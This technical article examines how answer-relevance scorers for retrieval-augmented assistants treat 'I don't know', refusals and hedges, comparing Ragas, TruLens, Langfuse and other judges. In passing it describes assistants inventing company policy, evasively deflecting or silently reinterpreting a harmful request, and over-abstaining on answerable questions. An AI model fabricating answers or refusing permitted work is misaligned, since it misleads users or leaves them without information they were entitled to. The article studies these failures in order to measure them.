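# Scoring answer relevance without penalising honest refusals, caveats and uncertainty

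## What relevance scores measure and which honest answers they can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Es, James and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for this design in *Ragas*: a language model has no knowledge of events after its training, and even the largest models struggle to memorise facts that appear only rarely in their training text. Support chatbots and assistants that answer from a company's own documents commonly use RAG.

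Each stage can go wrong. The search may return the wrong pages, the model may add claims that the pages do not support, or the reply may be accurate and beside the point. Developers therefore grade the stages separately, and because human grading is slow they usually hand the work to a judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. TruLens' *The RAG Triad*, from the documentation of an open-source testing library, sets out the usual trio of scores:

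- Context relevance is how well each retrieved passage bears on the question.
- Groundedness, which some tools call faithfulness, is how far the retrieved documents support the claims in the answer. The judge takes the answer apart into single claims and looks for evidence for each.
- Answer relevance is how well the answer addresses the question. "Relevance score", without further qualification, means this one.

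Close equivalents of the Ragas library, which Es and colleagues introduced, remain in use. For example, *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, bases its assessment on Ragas-type faithfulness and answer relevance, plus two scores for the retrieved text.

These scores can differ for the same answer. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from a monitoring software company, gives two examples. A system with a weak search stage may accurately summarise the wrong documents, which makes its answer grounded but irrelevant. A strong model with no documents tends to produce answers that are relevant but ungrounded. Relevance is also distinct from truth. Es and colleagues deliberately left factual accuracy out of their definition and penalised incomplete or redundant answers instead. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics*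 (2025), by the team behind TruLens, warns that an incorrect answer can still score as perfectly relevant.

### Why developers use it, and the fault it exists to catch

A relevance judge needs only the question and the answer, whereas many other ways of marking an answer also need a reference answer that someone has to write or check in advance. Es and colleagues designed their scores to work without one because people building a RAG system usually have no reference answers. According to Langfuse, this means that a list of real user questions is a complete test set, and that the same judge can run on live traffic, where reference answers never exist. Its guide suggests scoring 5 to 10 percent of that traffic, which is usually enough to show a trend.

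The relevance score exists to catch fluent replies that don't answer the question. Langfuse's guide calls this the most common failure in question-answering products, ahead of wrong facts, though it gives no figures for that ranking. It describes three forms: answering a related question, answering half of a two-part question, and deflecting outright. Neither of the other two scores would reveal this failure, because an evasive reply can draw on well-chosen passages and contain nothing unsupported.

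A non-answer is any response that does not supply the information asked for, whether honest or evasive. The best evidence on how hard it is to tell honest non-answers from evasive ones comes from political interviews. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) was a competition to classify 3,445 question-and-answer pairs from interviews with US presidents, plus a new test set. Annotators labelled each reply as clear, ambivalent or a clear non-reply, then assigned it to one of nine finer types. "I don't know", an open refusal and a request for clarification all count as clear non-replies. Dodges and deflections count as ambivalent because they keep the form of an answer.

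Three annotators labelled the same 317 pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.97 when separating clear replies from clear non-replies, but only 0.65 and 0.71 when one of the two categories was "ambivalent". Software results were similar, with the best competition entry scoring 0.89 out of 1 on the three broad categories and 0.68 on the nine types, though nine categories would be harder than three in any case. The replies came from presidents rather than chatbots, and the competition involved no relevance score, so the results apply here only by analogy. They suggest that a score meant to catch skilful dodges is most likely to miss them if it fails all non-answers alike, because a plain "I don't know" is easier to recognise.

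### Honest replies that resemble evasion

Several kinds of honest response can look evasive. In an abstention, the system does not answer because it lacks knowledge or evidence. A partial answer gives what the documents contain and names what is missing. A correction addresses a false premise, which is an untrue assumption in the question. A caveat is a warning or limit attached to an answer, and a hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain. A request for clarification asks which of several questions the user means. In a safety refusal, the system does not answer because it judges that it should not help. The examples below come from an invented assistant that answers employees' questions from a staff handbook.

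| Kind | Question | Honest reply | Evasive reply that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | How much parental leave do contractors get? | I found nothing in the handbook about leave for contractors. | Leave depends on many things, and the company cares about families. |
| Partial answer | What is the mileage rate, and does it cover electric cars? | It is 40p a mile. I found nothing about electric cars. | It is 40p a mile, and claims are due by the end of the month. |
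| Correction of a false premise | When do we get the gym allowance? | There is no gym allowance. It ended in 2024. | That isn't really the right way to think about benefits. |
| Caveat or hedge | Can I carry over unused leave? | Yes, up to five days, with your manager's approval. This page dates from 2023, so the limit may have changed. | It may be possible in some circumstances. |
| Request for clarification | How long is my notice period? | Are you still on probation? The period is different afterwards. | What do you mean by notice? |
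| Safety refusal | How can I read my manager's email without her knowing? | I won't help with reading someone else's email. | Here is how to set up your own email account. |

After each honest reply, the employee knows what is missing, wrong or uncertain and can ask somebody. The evasive replies hide this. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, makes a similar distinction. It classes ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, says the model should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". A crude rubric can easily miss this distinction. Ragas, for example, gives zero to "noncommittal" answers,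 and both replies in the first row of the table fit that description.

A few words may not be enough to tell whether a request for clarification is sincere. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, asks them to pose clarifying questions where appropriate, so a developer may well want more of these. But a question can also be a way to avoid answering. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in the political competition, describes a 2017 exchange in which an interviewer asked about "his role in Syria and the region" and got the reply "Whose role?" The classifier labelled this reply ambivalent, but the correct label was a clear non-reply, and the classifier's developers read the two words as pure deflection. A reader who had not seen the previous question could reasonably think them sincere. The honest reply in the table is easier to defend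 because it includes the reason for asking.

Research terms tend to blur two kinds of partial answer. Wen and colleagues use "partial abstention" for replies that may both answer and abstain, and their example is a reply that says it cannot answer and then guesses. According to *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, most RAG benchmarks treat abstention as a yes-or-no matter; the study adds a hedge category for these mixed replies. The mileage answer in the table, by contrast, answers one part of the question firmly and abstains on the other, without contradicting itself. The evasive version gives the same fact about the rate and differs only in not mentioning electric cars.

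Safety refusals and abstentions can use the same words ("I can't help with that") for different reasons. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines them so that a model making a safety refusal may be able to comply, while a model that abstains lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. An honest refusal is open about being a refusal. Anthropic allows its model to withhold its reasons, but not to hide that it is declining or to present a deliberately worse reply as its best effort. Open refusal also seems to be the norm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests each and found the refusals explicit overall, though it notes that a model can also silently reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one, as in the last row of the table.

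Many researchers use "abstention" for most of these kinds at once. The judge prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts both "I don't know" and pointing out a problem in the question as abstention. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a RAG benchmark, separates the two and shows what merging them would hide. Under a lenient rule that credits both, two model families score almost the same, 72.0% and 73.9%, although one of them, Command A, answers "I don't know" far more often than the other. The merged figure measures how often a model declines but gives little idea of whether it can recognise a gap in its knowledge, which a developer needs to know to repair a system.

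### What the question and answer alone cannot settle

A non-answer can be honestly worded and still be wrong. "I found nothing in the handbook about leave for contractors" is the right reply if the handbook does not cover the point, but a failure if page 12 gives the figure. A question is answerable if its answer can be drawn from the documents supplied, and over-abstention is declining to answer questions that the system could have answered correctly. Relevance scores are easy to run because the judge receives only the question and the answer, but with only those it cannot tell a correct abstention from a needless one.

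*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, states that its answer metrics "were not designed to measure IDK ['I don't know'] correctly". It first runs a separate detector that identifies such replies with over 97% accuracy.

Langfuse argues that a judge should mark every refusal as not relevant, even when refusing was right, because a refusal does not address the question. If the judge passes refusals, the score will stay steady while the model grows more and more cautious, so Langfuse recommends counting refusals separately. This is a sound argument about what "relevant" should mean. It also guards against a real danger, but only if somebody looks at the second count, and even that count does not separate right refusals from wrong ones. This becomes a problem when people or software treat a low relevance score as proof that the system did badly. The share of correct, honest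 non-answers that a scorer marks as failures can be called its false penalty rate. This is not a standard term, but the rate is easy to measure once someone has labelled which questions are answerable.

### Report, filter, reward

The harm a false penalty does depends on how the score is used. Some scores are only reported to a developer, who watches the average and reads some of the failing answers. Langfuse's live scoring works this way. The scores arrive separately from the replies, and the guide describes them as a monitoring signal, not a guardrail. A low average may mislead the developer into, say, rewriting the prompt so that the model declines less often. But users still get the honest replies until the prompt changes, and the developer can correct the mistake after looking more closely at the data.

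A relevance filter blocks, replaces or regenerates answers whose relevance score falls below a threshold, so scoring an honest answer too low can harm the user directly. An employee who asks about something outside the handbook may get an error message instead of being told that the handbook doesn't cover it. If the system regenerates answers until one passes, the employee may get a made-up answer.

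When a relevance score is used as a training reward, it changes the model itself, including how it answers questions the judge never saw. A training signal can be designed to penalise needless abstention. *ERA* (2026), a training method for RAG models, pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and makes "I don't know" the rejected response when both the model's own knowledge and the retrieved documents support the correct answer. A relevance score that gives every "I don't know" the lowest mark also penalises abstention when it is the right response. Wen and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that models may learn to decline too often if the preference data favour abstention.

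### An invented example: three handbook assistants

Suppose employees ask the staff-handbook assistant 100 questions, and the handbook contains the answers to 80 of them. Three hypothetical versions of the assistant handle these questions as follows.

| System | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: invented answer | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
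| A | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 38 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

System A answers all 100 questions, and its made-up answers to the 20 that the handbook doesn't cover are fluent and relevant. System B gives the same replies as A to the 80 answerable questions and, for the other 20, tells the employee that it found nothing in the handbook. System C says it found nothing 60 times, though the handbook contained the answer in 40 of those cases.

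B is better than A, since the two differ only where A makes things up. C misleads 2 people with wrong or invented answers, compared with 30 for A, but it leaves 40 employees without information that the handbook contained. Whether C is better than A depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in that workplace. A wrong notice period, for example, matters more than a wrong date for the summer party.

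## Check how your scorer treats "I don't know"

A scorer's rule for non-answers may be in its formula, the judge's prompt, the sample judgements supplied with that prompt, or the code that turns the judge's output into a number. Product documentation may explain only the formula, so it is worth searching the prompt and code for "noncommittal", "evasive", "refusal", "decline" and "I don't know". It also helps to check what the judge is given, because if it gets only the question and answer, its score for an abstention depends on a fixed rule or on the judge model's default behaviour.

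### How Ragas arrives at a score

Ragas works backwards from the answer. If an answer addresses a question, somebody who saw only the answer should be able to guess what the question was. Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the current documentation page for this score, gives the following procedure:

1. A language model reads the answer and writes a question that would fit it. By default it does this three times.
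2. An embedding model converts the user's question and each generated question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. The software compares each generated question with the user's question by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Negative values are possible but unusual.
4. The score is the average of these similarities.

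In symbols, with N generated questions, E_o for the numbers representing the user's question and E_g,i for those representing the i-th generated question:

$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(E_{g,i},\,E_o)$$

In the documentation's example, a user asks where France is and what its capital is. A model given the answer "France is in western Europe" might generate three questions about location and none about the capital, so their similarity to the user's question is lower than for an answer that also names Paris.

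Es and colleagues defined the score this way in 2023, with no special treatment of non-answers. On its own, the formula tends to give a high score to an abstention that repeats the topic of the question. For example, a model can easily work out from "I found nothing in the handbook about leave for contractors" that somebody asked about leave for contractors. The similarity would then be high even though the employee still had no answer.

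The original tests could not have shown how Ragas scores a correct "I don't know", because they included no unanswerable questions. Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages, had ChatGPT write a question that each page fully answered, and then asked it for a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one. Ragas's choice between the two matched the human annotators' in 78% of cases, compared with 52% when ChatGPT was asked to mark answers out of ten and 40% when it was asked to pick the better one. This is decent evidence that the formula can detect missing information in answers to answerable questions.

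### The noncommittal flag

By May 2024 the library had an extra step. Panic (2024), in *Ragas Evaluation*, went through the prompts and calculations and found that the model that writes the questions also decides whether the answer is noncommittal. The prompt defines a noncommittal answer as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous" and gives "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples. GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* reproduces the same wording. If the model raises the flag, the software multiplies the average similarity by zero:

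$$\text{final score} = \text{answer relevance} \times (1 - f)$$

Here f is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, so an answer with an average similarity of 0.90 scores either 0.90 or 0.

One of the sample judgements in the prompt shows why Ragas needed some rule. The sample answer begins "I don't know about the groundbreaking feature of the smartphone invented in 2023", and the judge's expected output is an almost perfect reconstruction of the question, "What was the groundbreaking feature of the smartphone invented in 2023?" Without the flag, this abstention could score as well as a real answer.

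The same sample is an imperfect guide to honest abstention because its passage contains the answer (the battery lasts a month). The reply abstained needlessly, so zero is a defensible mark. But the written instruction makes no exception for passages that lack the answer, so the judge would presumably flag an abstention there too. The definition doesn't settle the matter either. "I found nothing in the handbook about leave for contractors" isn't evasive, vague or ambiguous, but it is similar to "I don't know", so a judge could reasonably flag it or let it pass.

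Newer versions make the distinction even harder. Ragas' *Answer Relevance*, an older documentation page, lists the retrieved context among the inputs, but the later version of the score, described in Ragas' *Metrics* reference, requires only the question and the response. A judge with only those two inputs has no passages to check an abstention against, and rewriting the prompt can't fix that.

### One flag or all of them

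With each question it generates, the model also labels the answer as noncommittal or not. These labels may differ for a borderline reply, so the code has to combine them. In the version Panic described, one noncommittal label was enough to set the score to zero. The reimplementation of the Ragas score documented in NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* sets the score to zero only if every generation labels the answer noncommittal, which NomaDamas describes as the core logic of Ragas.

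Ragas therefore probably changed from "any" to "all" after May 2024, although the developers of the reimplementation could have made the change themselves. A team that depends on the score should check how the source code of its installed version combines the flags. It should also check which class it imports, because the current documentation describes both a new interface and a legacy one that Ragas plans to remove. The release notes for version 0.3.9, hosted by SourceForge (2025), show that developers were still moving other scores to the new interface in November 2025.

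The difference matters most for replies that are hard for the judge to classify. Suppose the judge has a 30% chance of flagging a reply in each of three independent decisions. The reply then scores zero about 66% of the time under the "any" rule (1 − 0.7³) and about 3% of the time under the "all" rule (0.3³). The same model's decisions on the same reply are unlikely to be independent, so the true gap is probably smaller, but the choice of rule could still determine whether a carefully hedged answer passes.

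Ragas calls the number of generated questions "strictness" and recommends values from 3 to 5. Raising it makes the scorer harsher on borderline replies under the "any" rule but, despite the setting's name, more lenient under the "all" rule. With five questions and the same 30% chance, the "any" rule gives the reply a zero about 83% of the time, and the "all" rule does so about 0.2% of the time.

The two documentation pages and the programmers' reference mention none of this in their descriptions of the score. They give the formula and state that the score penalises incomplete or redundant answers, so a developer who relied on them would not expect an honest "I don't know" to get zero. Developers can also encounter the rule through MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments, which can run Ragas scorers, according to Databricks' documentation.

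Exact zeros in a column of Ragas scores are nearly always flagged answers, because an average of several cosine similarities is almost never exactly zero by chance. Counting them separately shows how much of a low average is due to non-answers and how much to off-topic answers. Reading a few dozen of them gives a first impression of whether they were evasive.

### Judges with a written rule

Many relevance scorers skip the generated questions and simply ask a judge for a mark. Their rules are easier to find because they are in the prompt. (DeepEval, which instead divides the number of relevant statements by the total number of statements, is a different design.)

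Snowflake published the full TruLens prompts in 2025. The judge scores answer relevance from 0 to 3, and the criteria assign 0 to "I don't know" and model refusals, the same score as a response that is "confidently FALSE". In practice, a false answer may score higher than an honest "I don't know" because the judge does not receive the handbook. The criteria suggest a 3 for an invented leave figure that sounds plausible and answers the whole question.

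The groundedness prompt scores the same words the opposite way. Snowflake tells that judge to treat admissions of uncertainty or of not knowing as abstentions and give them the maximum score of 3. This is sensible for groundedness, because an abstention makes no claim about leave that the documents would need to support, but it also gives full marks to needless abstentions.

The relevance and groundedness marks are more informative separately than averaged. If an invented leave figure gets 3 for relevance and 0 for groundedness, and an honest abstention gets 0 for relevance and 3 for groundedness, both average 1.5. A developer who saw only the average could not tell a system that makes up company policy from one that reports it found nothing.

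*Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026), which compares ways to cut theses into passages for retrieval, merges Ragas faithfulness and answer relevance into a single "Answer Quality Score". The stated purpose is to penalise confident but unsupported answers, which a relevance score alone would let through. That is a good reason to add faithfulness. But if the installed version of Ragas applies the noncommittal rule, the merged score also penalises the generator for declining to answer when poor chunking keeps the right passage from being retrieved. The chunking method deserves a low mark in that case, but declining may have been the best reply available.

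Langfuse's prompt asks the judge for a pass or fail, and a deflection or an "I don't know" also fails, "even if refusing was appropriate". Langfuse prefers this to a five-point scale because it considers the difference between a 3 and a 4 arbitrary. Its design is distinctive because the judge also returns a true-or-false value called "refusal" in the same reply, so counting refusals needs no extra model call.

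Langfuse and Ragas both give refusals a zero, but their methods are less alike than Langfuse says. Ragas multiplies its flag into the final score and returns one number. Langfuse keeps the two values separate, and its argument for a strict rule depends mostly on that separation.

The Langfuse prompt lists refusals, deflections and "I don't know" together as reasons to fail an answer, but does not define which of them should set the refusal value to true. A judge might record "I found nothing about leave for contractors" as irrelevant and not a refusal, which would make it look the same as an answer about the wrong subject. Developers who adopt the prompt should add a definition, and preferably use separate values for abstentions, safety refusals and deflections. The sample program saves the refusal value for every answer but defines an overall average only for relevance, so anyone who copies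 it should add an average for refusals too.

### A Danish encyclopedia that gives deferrals the lowest mark

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the question-answering service of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which draws on about 240,000 articles. When a search finds no relevant documents, the service defers instead of speculating. Using a language model to rewrite or enrich every query before the search is slow and expensive, so Hussain and Nielbo asked whether the service needs this step or whether an ordinary search would often be enough.

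Hussain and Nielbo ran five search methods on 1,000 real queries and 3,000 synthetic ones, and a judge model scored the 20,000 results from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, answer relevance and retrieval quality. Their prompt instructs the judge to give 1 for relevance to an answer that says it cannot find the information or explains that the sources do not contain it. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do NOT reward a refusal with a high score for being transparent." This would be unnecessary if judges never gave credit for transparency, which suggests that a judge may do so when its prompt has no such rule.

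The overall quality score was the average of faithfulness and answer relevance, except that a query automatically got 1 if its search returned no documents. This is harsher than the TruLens prompts, under which a deferral would get the lowest mark for relevance but the highest for groundedness.

The published figures show how much this choice matters. On real queries, the "Hybrid" method, which combines keyword search with search by meaning, found documents for 72.2% of queries, and its answers averaged 4.335 on those. Scoring each remaining query as 1 gives the published overall score of 3.408. HyDE, which takes more compute, has a language model write a hypothetical answer and searches for documents that resemble it. It found documents for 86.4% of queries and averaged 4.407 on those, which gives an overall score of 3.944.

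Now suppose a deferral got 5 for faithfulness and 1 for relevance, averaging 3 overall. Hybrid would rise to about 3.96 and HyDE to about 4.22, so HyDE's lead would shrink from 0.54 points to 0.25. More than half of the measured lead therefore depends on the mark for a deferral. The order is robust, since a deferral would have to earn about 4.8 out of 5 before Hybrid overtook HyDE.

Hussain and Nielbo report the average for answered queries separately, and acknowledge among the limitations that their deferral policy makes finding documents the dominant factor in quality by construction. The rule suits their purpose, which was to learn how often each search method left a reader with nothing, as a deferral does. But they did not label which queries the encyclopedia could answer, so a correct deferral on a subject it does not cover gets the same 1 as a deferral caused by a poor search.

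Hussain and Nielbo used relevance scores to rank the search methods, to choose among sequences of methods, and to label the best method for each query when training software to pick one in advance. That software performed poorly. The scores did not decide what an individual reader saw, because the recommended design starts with Hybrid and moves to a method that needs more computation only if the search returns no documents, which can be checked without a judge. This sequence scored 4.084, against 3.944 for always using HyDE, and cut the average response time by about 32%.

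Three human annotators also marked 100 of the results on the same scales, and their average marks for answer relevance tracked the judge's fairly closely (rank correlation 0.78). Cohen, Houri and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.65, on a different measure, for the relevance judge in *RAGXplain*, their evaluation framework that explains its scores in words. Their annotators worked from the judge's prompts. Such agreement is evidence that a judge applies a rubric much as a person would, but not that the rubric has the right rule for abstentions, because people who follow an instruction to give abstentions a 1 will also give them a 1.

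### Judges without a stated rule

Other prompts have no rule for refusals or "I don't know". Comet's *Answer relevance* gives one example, the prompt used by its evaluation tool, Opik. The judge scores the answer from 0.0 to 1.0 on how well it fits the user's question, needs and context. Opik requires the context by default, so the judge can in principle detect that the retrieved passages don't cover contractors. It might then rate "I found nothing about leave for contractors" as the most relevant answer possible. It might equally give that reply a very low score for providing no relevant information.

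Strands Agents' *Response Relevance Evaluator* has a similar gap in its five-level scale. The lowest level is for responses completely unrelated to the question, and the middle level is for those that partially address it. An abstention that names the missing information is related to the question but doesn't answer any part of it, and none of the level descriptions covers this case.

A judge prompt with no rule for "I don't know" is not necessarily fairer than one that scores it zero. Without a rule, the score may depend on the judge model, the exact wording of the reply, or chance. If the supplier updates the judge model or the team upgrades to a new one, the relevance score could rise or fall even though the team's own system hasn't changed.

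A developer should read the complete prompt that the judge receives before concluding that a scorer has no rule for abstentions. Opik's template, for example, has a slot that the software fills with sample judgements, and a single sample that gives an abstention a low mark can act as a rule. The developer should then submit one honest abstention several times, with and without a passage that contains the answer, and read the judge's explanations as well as its marks. "The response does not provide the requested figure" reflects a different standard from "the response correctly notes that the context lacks this information", and a judge that gives both explanations for the same reply has no stable standard.

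The scorers compare as follows.

| Scorer | Mark for "I don't know" | What else it records about the non-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula by Es and colleagues | No rule; can be high if the reply repeats the topic | Nothing |
| Ragas as described by Panic | 0 if any flag is raised | Nothing, though an exact 0 gives it away |
| Reimplementation by NomaDamas | 0 if all flags are raised | Nothing, though an exact 0 gives it away |
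| TruLens prompts from Snowflake | 0 out of 3 | Maximum groundedness, 3 out of 3 |
| Langfuse | Fail | A separate refusal value |
| Encyclopedia study by Hussain and Nielbo | 1 out of 5 | Whether the search found documents |
| Opik, from Comet | No rule in the instructions | A written reason |
| Strands Agents | Not covered by the level descriptions | Depends on the judge's comments |

### What the zero does to the three handbook assistants

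The invented handbook assistants show the effect on a ranking. Suppose a scorer gives 0.90 to any on-topic answer, true or false, and 0 to any non-answer.

| System | On-topic answers | Non-answers | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which invents answers to the 20 unanswerable questions | 100 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B, which declines those 20 | 80 | 20 | 0.72 |
| C, which declines those 20 and another 40 that it could have answered | 40 | 60 | 0.36 |

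A scores 0.18 higher than B only because the scorer penalises B for not making things up. The scorer fails all 20 of B's correct abstentions, a false penalty rate of 100%. Any scorer that consistently applies a zero rule will have that rate, however accurate its judge.

The average also depends on what people ask. If the handbook answered only 60 of the 100 questions instead of 80, perhaps because the company had just hired its first contractors, B would answer 60 and decline 40. Its score would fall from 0.72 to 0.54 although its behaviour had not changed, while A's would stay at 0.90 even though it invented twice as many answers.

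### The case for scoring a non-answer as irrelevant

Despite these results, there is a good argument for scoring "I don't know" as zero, which Langfuse sets out most fully. Relevance is a narrower idea than appropriateness. An employee who asks how much leave contractors get, and learns that the handbook does not cover it, still doesn't have an answer. A score that gave the reply full marks for relevance would actually be measuring whether the reply was appropriate.

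Giving non-answers full marks also hides excessive caution. If the scorer gave them 0.90 as well, A, B and C would all average 0.90, and the score wouldn't show that C declined to answer 40 employees whose questions the handbook answered. Even a system that declined every question would get 0.90. Scoring non-answers as zero lowers C's average to 0.36, which would presumably prompt someone to investigate.

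The defence is stronger when the judge can't see the documents. If the prompt asked for high marks for honest abstentions and low marks for needless ones, the judge would have to guess which was which, and would probably reward whichever reply sounded most sincere. It can at least apply the zero consistently.

It also draws attention to missing information. B's score of 0.72 fairly reflects that a fifth of employees' questions go unanswered, and adding a page about contractors to the handbook may help. This was the most important thing to measure for the Danish encyclopedia, where the aim was to compare search methods. Scoring each property separately makes such problems easier to trace, which is why Langfuse objects to a blended quality score.

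This is persuasive as long as someone reads the refusal score beside the relevance score. In the example, the refusal rates are 0% for A, 20% for B and 60% for C. Dividing each relevance score by the share of questions answered gives 0.90 every time (0.72 ÷ 0.80 for B, 0.36 ÷ 0.40 for C). So the developer can see that all three systems stay on topic when they answer, and that their relevance scores differ only because they decline at different rates. The developer would also see if refusals rose after a change to the prompt. Scoring a refusal as zero does no harm here, because nobody treats the zero as a judgement of the reply's quality.

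The defence fails when the relevance score is used on its own. A ranking by relevance puts A first, so a team that relies on it will choose the system that invents company policy. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block all 20 of B's honest abstentions and let through all 20 of A's inventions. Used as a training reward, the score gives 0.90 to an invented answer and 0 to an honest abstention, even when the invention has no chance of being right. In each of these uses, low relevance counts against a reply, so the distinction between relevance and appropriateness, on which the defence rests, is lost.

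Langfuse does not recommend its judge for such uses, but a score is easy to reuse. Someone may chart average relevance over time, and a colleague may later use that average to choose between two models without knowing that a refusal count exists. A team that keeps the zero for refusals should therefore store, display and share the relevance score together with the refusal rate.

Even together, the relevance score and refusal rate don't show what matters most, which is whether an assistant declines the right questions. A fourth assistant could decline 20 questions that the handbook answers and invent answers to the 20 that it doesn't. It would have the same relevance score (0.72) and refusal rate (20%) as B. To tell the two assistants apart, somebody has to find out which questions the handbook can answer.

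## Label which questions the sources can answer, then score accordingly

A scorer can treat "I don't know" fairly if it has data on whether the documents contain an answer and whether the system declined to give one. A judge that sees only the question and the reply can't determine whether the documents contain an answer, so a team usually labels a fixed set of test questions in advance, then runs a detector on the replies to find those that decline to answer.

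### What "answerable" means

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that a labeller can apply without knowing the correct answer. A set of passages is sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the passages. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a location for a question about someone's birthplace.

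The definition comes with rulings on several hard cases:

- A labeller may combine facts from different passages but may not fill gaps. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born. It does if the passages add that all of her children were born there.
- If two people called Mia play different sports, the question "What sport does Mia play?" has sufficient context as long as the passages tell the two apart and give a sport for each.
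- "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does.
- Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information is insufficient.

Passages can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. Suppose an outdated handbook page gives contractors ten days of leave and the real figure is now fifteen. The question counts as answerable, and an assistant that replies "ten days" has used its documents properly, although someone else has to correct the page.

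The labeller also needs to know which documents to use. Labels based on the retrieved passages test what the language model does with the text it receives, while labels based on the whole handbook test the complete system, including the search. The same question can get a different label depending on which documents are used, so the choice affects which part of the system a bad result is attributed to.

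### Labelling by hand and by model

The annotators for *MTRAG* labelled questions as they wrote them. They typed a question into a chat application, read the passages that the search returned, searched for better ones themselves, and recorded whether the passages answered the question fully, partly or not at all. A second round of annotators reviewed the conversations. This is slow, but it catches answers that the system's own search missed. The follow-up benchmark, *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), calls a question unanswerable when the annotator could find no relevant passages, which doesn't prove that none exist.

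A language model can do the same job faster. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-and-passage pairs by hand. They chose difficult pairs, in which the passages often mentioned the right person or place without answering the question, and compared five automatic labellers with the human labels. The error counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Labeller | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy | Insufficient passages called sufficient (of 53) | Sufficient passages called insufficient (of 62) |
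|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper judge model | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| TRUE-NLI, which checks whether the passages entail the correct answer | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| A text search for the correct answer | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

One worked example in the prompt cut Gemini's errors from 15 to 8, so it is worth writing one from the team's own documents. The kind of error also matters, because labelling insufficient passages as sufficient makes a correct abstention look like a failure. FLAMe made that mistake 10 times in 53. Because the test used only 115 pairs, the best labeller's true accuracy on similar material could be from about 87% to 96%. Newer models may well do better, but a team should still label about 100 of its own questions by hand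 and compare them with the model's labels.

Joren and colleagues then used the best labeller to study how models behave. Larger models did well when the passages were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they were not. Supplying documents seemed to make models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. Insufficient passages are common. In MuSiQue, a standard benchmark, 55.4% of the sampled questions had them.

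Models also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap with knowledge from its training. A team therefore has to decide whether it wants correct answers that the passages don't support. They may be welcome in a general encyclopedia service, but an employer probably doesn't want its handbook assistant to state company policy from memory.

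### Building questions the sources cannot answer

Most test sets consist of questions written from the documents, so the documents answer nearly all of them. The team has to add questions that the documents can't answer. The best place to start is with questions users have already asked without success, and several methods can supply more.

*Evaluating RAG chat apps* (Fox, 2024), a developer's blog post, offers an early practical scheme for sorting questions that should produce an "I don't know" into three groups. The model knows the answers to "uncitable" questions from training, but the sources don't contain them. These questions may be related or unrelated to the sources' subject. "Unknowable" questions are on the sources' subject but have no public answer. "Nonsensical" questions would make a person ask what the user meant. Fox's example of a related uncitable question that a model may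 answer anyway is whether to stay home from work with the flu. The company handbooks gave no advice on this, yet the assistant said yes and cited pages about health insurance.

A judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how plainly it said that it didn't know, with 4 or 5 as a pass. An app built on Fox's own blog passed 68% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rewriting the prompt did not help, but changing to GPT-4 raised the figure to 75%. These models are long out of date, but Fox's warning about the questions is still useful. A model generated them, and many of the "unknowable" ones turned out to be knowable or doubtful, so Fox replaced them by hand. A year later, *MTRAG* reported the same problem with generating unanswerable questions automatically, because the model kept writing questions that the documents at least partly answered.

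Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, automated the work with a framework called UAEval4RAG, which takes any document collection and writes six kinds of request that a system should not simply answer. These are underspecified requests, false premises, nonsense, requests for a format the system can't produce (such as a photo), unsafe requests, and "out-of-database" questions, which are on topic but beyond the documents. Only the last kind matches the contractor question. To write one, the framework:

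1. extracts key phrases from the documents;
2. collects recent news articles about those phrases, which are unlikely to be in the collection;
3. has a language model write a question and answer from an article;
4. searches the collection for passages close to the question, and keeps the question only if none of them contains an answer.

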